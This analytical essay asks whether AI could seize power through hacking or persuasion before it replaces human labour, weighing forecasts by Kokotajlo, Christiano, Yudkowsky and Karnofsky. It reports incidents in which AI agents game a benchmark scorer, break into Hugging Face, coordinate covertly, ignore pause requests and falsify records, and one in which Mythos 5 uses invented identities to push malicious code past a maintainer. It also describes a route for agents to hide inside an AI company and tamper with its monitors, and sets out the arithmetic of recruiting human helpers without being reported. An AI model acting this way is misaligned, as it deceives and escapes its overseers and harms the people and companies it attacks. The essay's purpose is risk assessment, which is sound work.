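Alternative routes help in the same way. With ten independent plans, the chance that at least one worked would be about 31 per cent if each had a 3.7 per cent chance, but only about 2 per cent if each had a 0.2 per cent chance. Real plans would not be so independent, since an AI that is bad at managing people would be bad at it in all ten, and the first failure would put defenders on guard against the rest. However, the steps within a plan may also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. If the defenders are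 careless everywhere, success at one step makes success at the next more likely, so multiplying the steps' individual probabilities understates the danger.

The model also assumes that each skill helps with only one step, and anyone who claims that one skill could bring power has to challenge that assumption. Suppose an outstanding skill were enough to complete seven of the ten steps, because it brought in money, information and access as well as its direct result. The attacker would have only three weak steps left. With a 50 per cent chance at each, its overall chance would be 12.5 per cent. If hired people raised the chance at each to 90 per cent, its overall chance would be about 73 per cent. So the number of steps a skill can complete matters much more than how far the skill exceeds human ability.

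In the shortest chain that Kokotajlo describes, an AI is dangerous because its makers relied on a faulty safety method, and its opponents might be a small group of researchers who say so. The AI would only have to persuade people in power that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Persuading them would bring about a point of no return, though it would not yet give the AI control over anything.

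To replace human labour, an AI has to perform acceptably and cheaply in most jobs, whereas a takeover has to work only once and by only one route. In that respect, taking power is easier. But an employer wants its AI to succeed, and will check its work, repair mistakes and rearrange the job to suit it. The targets of a takeover will try to make the AI fail as soon as they notice what it is doing. A success rate that is good enough for a supervised assistant may therefore be far too low for a takeover.

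One objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power, so AI should affect the economy first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30 per cent of human tasks, and that by then it could well be able to do every task needed for at least one route past the point of no return. Whether this is plausible depends on how many tasks the route needs. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and AI can do 30 of them, chosen at random. The chance that these include three particular tasks is 2.5 per cent, and for ten particular tasks it is less than one in 500,000. The odds would be better if there were several routes, or if AI companies concentrated on skills that matter in a takeover, as they already do with computer security and research. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore reasonable if the route is short and uses skills that companies want anyway, but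 weak if the route is long.

### The bullseye objection

Some critics of takeover arguments argue that very few of the possible general intelligences could conquer the world. Humans are general intelligences, and none of the eight billion alive could do it alone. An AI that tried would have to plan strategy, influence people, control machinery, break and defend computer systems, invent weapons, manage engineering projects and run large organisations. On this view, it would need to be close to the best in all of these fields, because it would face specialists in each one.

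Almost nobody has that range of talent. If talents were unrelated, about eight people alive would be in the top thousandth of humanity in three given fields, and probably nobody would be in four. Talents tend to go together, so the true numbers are higher, but nobody leads the world in all seven.

The critics add that training removes the flaws that hurt a system in its own field but leaves others in place. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories never harmed his chess, and an AI could likewise be superb at its work but badly mistaken about matters that would come up only in a conquest. Some steps of a conquest would also be too complicated to calculate in advance, so the AI would have to experiment, and people could notice. Early failures would then lead to better monitoring and make later attempts harder.

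The usual reply is that AI skills, unlike human skills, improve together. A person who spends a year practising negotiation doesn't get better at chemistry, but between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models improved at nearly everything they could already do but had not mastered. Companies will also train AI in most of the fields on the critics' list, because a system that helps run a multinational firm needs nearly all of them. The strong correlations between benchmark scores give this reply some support.

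The reply defends the possibility of AI takeover well, but it concedes much of the case for a takeover through one skill, because an AI that was close to the best in seven such different fields would not be narrow. The critics, however, ask for more than a takeover requires. An attacker has to be outstanding only where its opponents can stop it, and elsewhere it can be adequate or get help. In the table above, an attacker with 90 per cent at every step still did well.

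So the most plausible early attacker is an AI with one or two outstanding skills and respectable ability in the other fields on the list. None of those fields requires lifting a patient or rewiring a house, and the AI might be too expensive for most employers. It would have much broader abilities than AlphaGo but still be well short of replacing human labour.

Karnofsky has given a reason to expect such an interval. He sees a solid chance that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers will arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable, though people tend to assume that scientists will be replaced much later. If AI took over truck driving, some three million American drivers would look for other work, as displaced workers have done for centuries. To leave them permanently unemployable, AI would have to outdo them at almost every task that anyone would pay for, including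 those that need deft hands or a human manner. Automating scientific research might depend less on these abilities.

This supports the order Kokotajlo has in mind, with two reservations. First, permanent unemployment is a stricter threshold than broad labour replacement. AI and robots could do most jobs more cheaply than people while displaced workers still found other work, so AI scientists could come after broad labour replacement but before mass unemployment. Second, much of science takes place in laboratories, where an AI without good robots would depend on people for physical work.

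### Whether growth would come first

Kokotajlo's third and last reason is delay. To accelerate the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants to make them, and displace established firms that paid for their equipment long ago. He thinks this might delay the economic effects by several years, while the political and military effects could arrive sooner. The Spanish conquest of Mexico took only two years, although he admits many wars last longer.

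Davidson's report models the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of mental tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. AI at the first stage would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson believes that AI at the second stage could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. The model's median for the time between the two stages is about three years, with a 10 per cent chance each of less than ten months and more than twelve years.

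Davidson's model leaves out most of the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. If the interval lasted three years and firms needed five to adopt each new ability, an AI able to disempower humanity would exist before firms had finished adopting even the first stage's abilities, so growth figures would give little warning. But in Davidson's model, as in Karnofsky's argument, the danger comes with AI that can do every kind of mental work. The model cannot predict when AI might become superhuman at persuasion or any other single skill.

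Slow adoption also needn't delay the threshold of broad labour replacement, because AI and robots can cross it before employers switch to them. Unions, regulators and cautious managers can postpone growth and unemployment without postponing that threshold. The years spent building robots do delay it, because machines can't replace most physical workers until there are enough robots at a low enough price.

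Paul Christiano expects AI to have large economic effects before it can take over. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly weaker one and will want to profit from it. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate, he reasons that if a given sum could train an AI able to take over the world, half that sum would probably have been well spent six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world. The investors would have made extraordinary profits during those six months.

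A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output grows very fast, yet total output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that rise began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total had therefore almost doubled over those four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling.

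In this example, growth due to AI would be about 2 per cent in the first year, 7 in the second, 20 in the third and 50 in the fourth. Someone watching the economy would see little in the first year and might dismiss the second year's growth as an ordinary boom. Even if Christiano is right about the two doublings, an AI could take power before the growth figures alarmed anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI takeover for two decades, expects even less notice. He thinks world output will stay close to its trend until an AI abruptly kills everyone. He and Christiano disagree mainly about whether a slightly weaker AI would have slightly weaker effects. Yudkowsky gives the example of a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. He also thinks an AI that could hide 95 per cent of its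 intentions would wait, while one certain it could hide them all would act, so people might never see a series of smaller attempts.

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that regulation limits how much time AI can save. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Christiano answers that firms can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. In 2026, AI has produced mathematical proofs but has had little effect on American payrolls, which partly supports Yudkowsky on this point. But mathematicians don't need a regulator's permission or a factory, and Christiano's scenario would also produce this contrast early on.

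Another weakness of the argument from profit is that the owners of a powerful AI may choose not to sell it. Kokotajlo describes a cold war in which rival powers keep their best AI research off the market, so growth never reflects what their systems can do. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. If companies hold back the most dangerous skills because of the danger, those skills will affect growth the least.

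Neither side claims certainty. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff, one too sudden for his slower doubling, at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) treats the order as an open question. In one of its paths, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. In another, AI spreads through many industries and makes many workers redundant before any such breakthrough. Forethought doubts that the first path deserves most of the attention it gets, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current systems already seem close to being able to change a great deal. It also says people can influence the order by investing in some uses of AI sooner than others.

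Kokotajlo also sketches an argument that growth is a poor guide to the danger, whichever of these forecasts is right. If the AI skills that matter for power arrive together, AI might pass quickly from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and at great expense, to doing everything well and cheaply. That would make a sudden takeover more likely, and growth would accelerate only afterwards. If the skills arrive separately, those that speed up growth may come before or after those that bring power.

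The first branch of this argument holds only if the skills arrive quickly as well as together. Davidson's model also allows them to improve together over ten or fifteen years, which would give the economy time to respond at each stage. Christiano expects roughly this, and growth would then be a fairly good guide. Because the argument leaves this case out, it gives a reason not to rely on growth figures but doesn't show that they are useless.

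It gives even less support to the idea that an AI could take over with one skill. If the skills arrive together, no system would be ahead in only one for long, and an AI ready to take power would also be close to replacing most mental work, though capable robots and low prices might come later. If the skills arrive separately, an AI could use one skill to take power first, or it could replace a large share of workers while still lacking a skill that a takeover needs. The order would depend on which skill was ahead, how many steps of a takeover it could accomplish, and whether its failures stayed hidden.

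## Hacking

Hacking suits an early takeover better than most skills, because failed attempts often go unnoticed and one success can provide the passwords for the next. An AI that relied on hacking would have to find flaws in software, use them to break into computer systems, and gain money, secrets, computing power or control of machines. It would then have to turn those gains into power that people could not take back. The table shows how far AI systems got with each step in the main tests and incidents of 2026.

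| Link | Strongest evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Thousands of serious ones in widely used software |
| Entering a network and spreading through it | Done in simulations and at a real company |
| Obtaining secrets and passwords | Done at the same company, on a limited scale |
| Controlling other people's computers | Dozens of servers, for about two days |
| Stealing money | Simulation only |
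| Controlling industrial machinery | Simulation only |
| Keeping access after people respond | New agents got out again after one clean-up, but later lost their access |
| Turning access into lasting power | None |

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their products before attackers had a similar tool. By late May it had about 50 partners, and together they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more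 organisations gained access in June. In August the company still offered the next version, Mythos 5, by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) responds to sceptics who suspected exaggeration. It treats finding a flaw and working out how to use it as separate skills. For the second, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

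The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credit for using the model, so its partners were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of the flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

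The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW rated Mythos Preview excellent or good at detecting flaws but only mediocre at judging whether commands were safe. An intruder that has to stay hidden probably also needs that kind of practical judgement. XBOW found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often matched Mythos Preview for less money.

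Defenders can use the same discoveries to repair their software, so a flaw helps an attacker only until somebody fixes it. Anthropic says the slow part used to be finding flaws and is now checking, disclosing and repairing them. An AI that could find and use flaws within hours would therefore have most of its opportunities before the flaws were repaired. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers would have to work much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

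### Taking over a simulated company

After getting into one machine, an attacker usually has to move through many others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to see whether AI can do this. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack, then works without human help.

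Progress on this test has been fast. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with the same amount of computing, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. With ten times as much computing, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

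AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the full simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in AISI's August results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the full company attack, and open models were about seven months behind.

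An AI needs to be very reliable to finish such a long chain six times in ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a single failure ended the attempt, its success rate at each step would be

0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984,

or about 98 per cent. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. If each step also had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who could end the attack, the chance of passing all 32 unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. The overall success rate would fall from 60 per cent to about 12. With a 1 per cent chance of detection at each step, it would fall only to about 43. The result therefore depends heavily on how alert the defenders are, which AISI had not yet tested. AISI accordingly concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company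 networks once it had access to them.

The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a more realistic test in September, setting 18 models against a defended corporate network and judging their success from the network's own logs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that four models took full control, but only Claude Mythos did so without a stolen employee login. Sensors recorded the intrusions, but the article doesn't mention any staff trying to remove the models. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

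Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in Booz Allen's ranking, but it rivalled Mythos once the firm added software that supplied hacking tools and kept the model on task. Withholding the best model therefore offers less protection than the ranking suggests. Booz Allen also tested nine leading models on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, and all nine scored zero, which suggests a limit to their skill. But the firm also says that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it, and The Next Web notes that it does not reconcile the two statements.

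### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without being told to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string to prove they succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work offline and separately from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

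METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal software service into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

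The agents were trying to get their answers accepted on the ExploitGym benchmark, not to gain political power. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had concluded from reading about the benchmark that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the operation did not improve the agents' scores.

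Even so, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week, they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in.

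Working together made the agents more dangerous than any one of them would have been alone. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. So many copies working together may supply some of the planning and teamwork that one hacking program would lack. However, the agents also duplicated work, got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

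The agents also depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on. Around the start of 12 July, many of their runs ended at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack lost every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The agents had shown they could enter other people's machines, but not that they could keep themselves running there. Running there at this scale would take a lot of computing. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days just to study the records.

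Hugging Face recovered quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and that AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the attackers had altered its public models or data. However, the leading commercial models refused to help with the analysis because the evidence looked like an attack, so Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own computers.

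Recovery at OpenAI was harder because the people responding did not understand what they had to clean up. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. On the day the service was running again, new agents found a way back onto the internet and set up another board.

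### An attack that a volunteer could stop

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

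In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When others publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They have found no real-world harm.

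The agent could not get this attack past the maintainer through technical skill. It had to win the maintainer's trust, and it was much worse at that than at programming. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking would probably meet such obstacles often, because people still approve code, payments and access to buildings. This is only mildly reassuring, because AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might overcome.

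Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within the rules, though it misbehaved in some properly configured runs too. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. As in the OpenAI case, the agent was trying to finish a test, and it sought access only for that purpose.

### The case that the danger is overrated

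A year before these incidents, Karnofsky had argued that people overrate the danger of AI cyberattacks. He called them the least convincing of the four main categories of AI risk in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. By then he worked at Anthropic, and his wife was its president and one of its founders, so he had a large financial stake in the company.

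Karnofsky begins his case with past cyberattacks. Researchers he worked with had listed all the harm from such attacks they could find, and he thought the list unimpressive. The greatest losses probably come from crimes such as sending companies false invoices, which rarely require a software flaw. There have been few attacks on power or water systems, and operators have usually restarted the equipment by hand within hours. Gunmen attacking such sites in person have done far more damage. He thinks even Russia, with the resources of a state, has achieved little against Ukraine through cyberattacks.

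The two incidents in 2026 are consistent with that record, since neither came close to a catastrophe. But past attackers never had enough skilled people, and an AI developer can start hundreds of capable agents in an afternoon, so what small groups of human hackers have done is a weaker guide to what those agents could do.

Manual recovery also remains a good defence against disruption, because operators know at once when a power station stops and can begin to restart it. But an intruder that leaves everything running doesn't alert them. OpenAI's failed clean-up shows that recovery achieves little when staff haven't understood the intrusion, so this part of Karnofsky's case applies much better to sabotage than to hidden control.

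Karnofsky could imagine AI causing a catastrophe through infrastructure, but only if it stood in for a whole team of people with different skills. He suspected that by the time AI could do that, there would be more serious dangers. The events of 2026 weaken this part of his case most. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents divided up an intrusion much as a human team would. Yet that year the best AI agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In computer intrusion, at least, AI could do a team's work well before it could cheaply replace most workers.

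That does not extend to the engineering a physical catastrophe would require. Mythos Preview attacked a simulated industrial system with seven steps and no defenders. A real plant has staff, safety equipment and manual controls, and a plan to harm a whole country would have to succeed at many plants before people reacted.

Karnofsky's argument about repairs has held up fairly well. Many of the worst attacks were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Worms did much less damage once automatic updates became common, although two large ones appeared in the year someone leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Karnofsky accepted that AI might discover more tools of that kind, but he expected friendly hackers to find the same flaws and fix them first. He suggested that AI companies give defenders early access to their models, and Project Glasswing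 did so nine months later. AISI has used several leading models in the same way, and in a two-week exercise it found and fixed several real faults in its own research platform.

This head start depends on companies owning the best AI hackers and choosing to share them with defenders first. Booz Allen expects most of the 18 models it tested to match Mythos within six months. An attacker can also exploit the unrepaired flaws for some time after defenders know about them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, thought operators of critical infrastructure might adopt the new tools too slowly, and he would not be shocked if an AI took down an electricity grid. He expected operators to improve their defences once such attacks began.

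Karnofsky's most durable point is that people can make hacking less useful by disconnecting things. They could take more equipment off the internet and require stronger proof of identity, returning partway to the world of 1990. They don't do this now because it is inconvenient. But even the most skilled AI can't hack a machine it has no means of reaching, so a frightened enough society could greatly reduce what a hacker could do.

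Disconnection is harder in practice than this suggests. OpenAI had already denied its agents direct internet access, and they got out through a service it had left available for installing software. AI companies also can't cut their models off from the computers that run them. People will put up with the inconvenience of disconnecting only after attacks have frightened them, which gives a patient intruder a reason to avoid visible damage.

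### From access to lasting power

Most of Karnofsky's case is about sudden, visible harm. To take over, an AI must also keep and use what it gains, and the difficulty of doing so is different for each kind of gain.

Money may be the easiest thing for the AI to steal. Anthropic tested its models on digital currency programs that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in the test, though only in simulation. Stolen money could pay for servers and human helpers, but a theft large enough to matter politically would set off a search for the thief. Stealing secrets is less likely to prompt a search, because the owner still has them. But to gain power from secrets, the AI would have to know whom to threaten or inform, which takes persuasion and political judgement. The AI could also take control of machinery and shut down a factory or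 a power plant, but the people there would not have to obey it for long if they could restart the equipment by hand.

Computing power is more valuable to an AI than to a human because the AI can use it to run copies of itself. To remain on hacked servers, as in Karnofsky's 2022 scenario, the AI would have to hide its electricity use and network traffic from the owners, who could switch the machines off. The agents of July 2026 did not reach the point of staying hidden on hacked servers.

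An AI company's own computers may be the best hiding place, since heavy use by AI systems is normal there. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes such a route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A group of agents sets up a hidden operation inside the company and tampers with the systems that should detect it. The agents then recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group comes to control the development of future systems. Governments and armed forces may depend on those systems by then, which would let the agents seize power directly.

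Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating on tests seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their attempts to falsify records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained false entries, though these were small trials and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. Her comparison is mainly about behaviour and does not mean that the agents had half the control a takeover requires. In July they had no lasting control over anything.

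Cotra expects leading agents to be able to set up the hidden operation within about six months of her post, or by around the end of February 2027. A commenter listed possible ways to complete a takeover, including a robot coup and a biological weapon, and thought most of them would not yet be available by then. Another commenter pointed out that Cotra's date applies only to the first step.

Each later step needs more than hacking. The agents would have to stay hidden while people kept supplying electricity and hardware, and in July they hid badly. OpenAI responded by quarantining the main model involved, delaying its largest training runs and spending more on monitoring. Karnofsky suggests in the same interview that an early AI's best strategy might be to do nothing suspicious and wait for people to put it in charge, and by that standard the July attack was a serious mistake.

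In Cotra's scenario, the agents also get closer to broad labour replacement over time. By the time companies and governments had delegated most of their work to AI, the systems would have to be good at much besides hacking, and would probably be cheap enough to replace many employees. The AIs might therefore seize power around the time AI could cheaply replace human labour, or later. People could lose the ability to prevent this much earlier, if the hidden agents controlled the monitoring and people kept training stronger models, believing that it still worked.

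## Persuasion and political strategy

An AI that could persuade people would not need every skill itself, because people could supply the skills it lacked. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI too clumsy to solve a Rubik's Cube, which can pay or persuade a person to solve it. Mythos 5 needed this ability in July 2026, when it tried and failed to get malicious code past a volunteer maintainer.

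Writers use "persuasion" for at least three abilities. An AI might change strangers' opinions, which could bring it votes, donations and public support. It might influence particular people through long relationships, which could bring it a few loyal helpers who can do physical tasks or who have passwords or official authority. Or it might plan and build coalitions against opponents, which could bring it whole organisations, with their engineers, lawyers and soldiers. Most of the experiments measure the first ability, which is probably the least useful for a takeover.

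### Changing a stranger's mind

Around 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). Later experiments largely support this prediction, at least for written conversations between strangers.

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. One month after conversations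 with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

The size of the model mattered less than how its developers trained and instructed it. Ten times as much computing in the initial training added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The successful methods worked mostly by increasing the number of checkable claims, but about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations.

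*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political conversation.

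| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from its speed. It wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the debaters they had coached, so it doesn't seem to have discovered a method of persuasion unknown to humans.

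Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The human persuaders also did not include politicians, experienced negotiators or anyone the listener already trusted. AI clearly outperforms the best people tested at written argument with strangers, but a lasting change of mind remains hard to produce.

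### From opinions to votes and actions

People can tell a survey that they have changed their minds without changing how they vote. AEI, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. The effects were larger in later tests around elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases. But advertising is a low standard, since it realistically shifts vote choice by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

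A more direct comparison with campaign material also favours AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. The study measured opinions immediately after the conversation or video.

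Actions are better evidence of influence than stated opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to supply facts was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already did. An AI that needed people to act would therefore do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents.

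AI can also persuade people to give small sums. In the experiment with canvassers, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier persuasion had a detectable effect. Signing a petition and donating pennies are real actions, but they carry far less risk than handing over a password or disobeying an order.

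In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead had 3,160 American voters use an assistant they had built for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

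The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the argument. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it had instructions to be discreet.

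A determined company could train its model to persuade more forcefully. This might have a larger effect, but it would also be easier to detect, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that an AI could quietly change a whole population's politics through ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about personal loyalty, because using a helpful assistant for twelve weeks is not much like a friendship.

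### Many persuaders and one accomplice

Karnofsky argued in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that extra brainpower does little to improve persuasion. He said that adding a million scientists to a field would make it progress much faster, but adding a million persuasion experts would achieve very little. Political campaigns have spent a lot of money and effort trying to change votes, and their best advice is still to stress the issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. He suspected that AI studies found large effects because the questions concerned matters people had never thought about and would not act on.

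The later evidence supports much of this. Coached elite debaters have far more talent and training than random members of the public, yet this added only five points. AI added about three more by writing faster, but people's reading speed limits how much further that can go. Persuaders also compete for the same limited attention, whereas scientific discoveries build on one another. But the petitions and donations show that AI can influence behaviour as well as survey answers, at least when little is at stake.

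The argument is weakest where an AI needs only a few helpers. Suppose that it approaches people one at a time, that each has a chance *a* of agreeing to help and a chance *r* of reporting the approach, and that the rest do nothing. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

a ÷ (a + r).

For an AI seeking human help, avoiding exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. In an invented example, one person in 1,000 would agree to help the AI and one in 100 would report it, which gives it about a 9 per cent chance of recruiting someone before anyone reports it. Making the AI three times as persuasive raises that chance to 23 per cent, while instead cutting reports to one in 10,000 raises it to 91 per cent.

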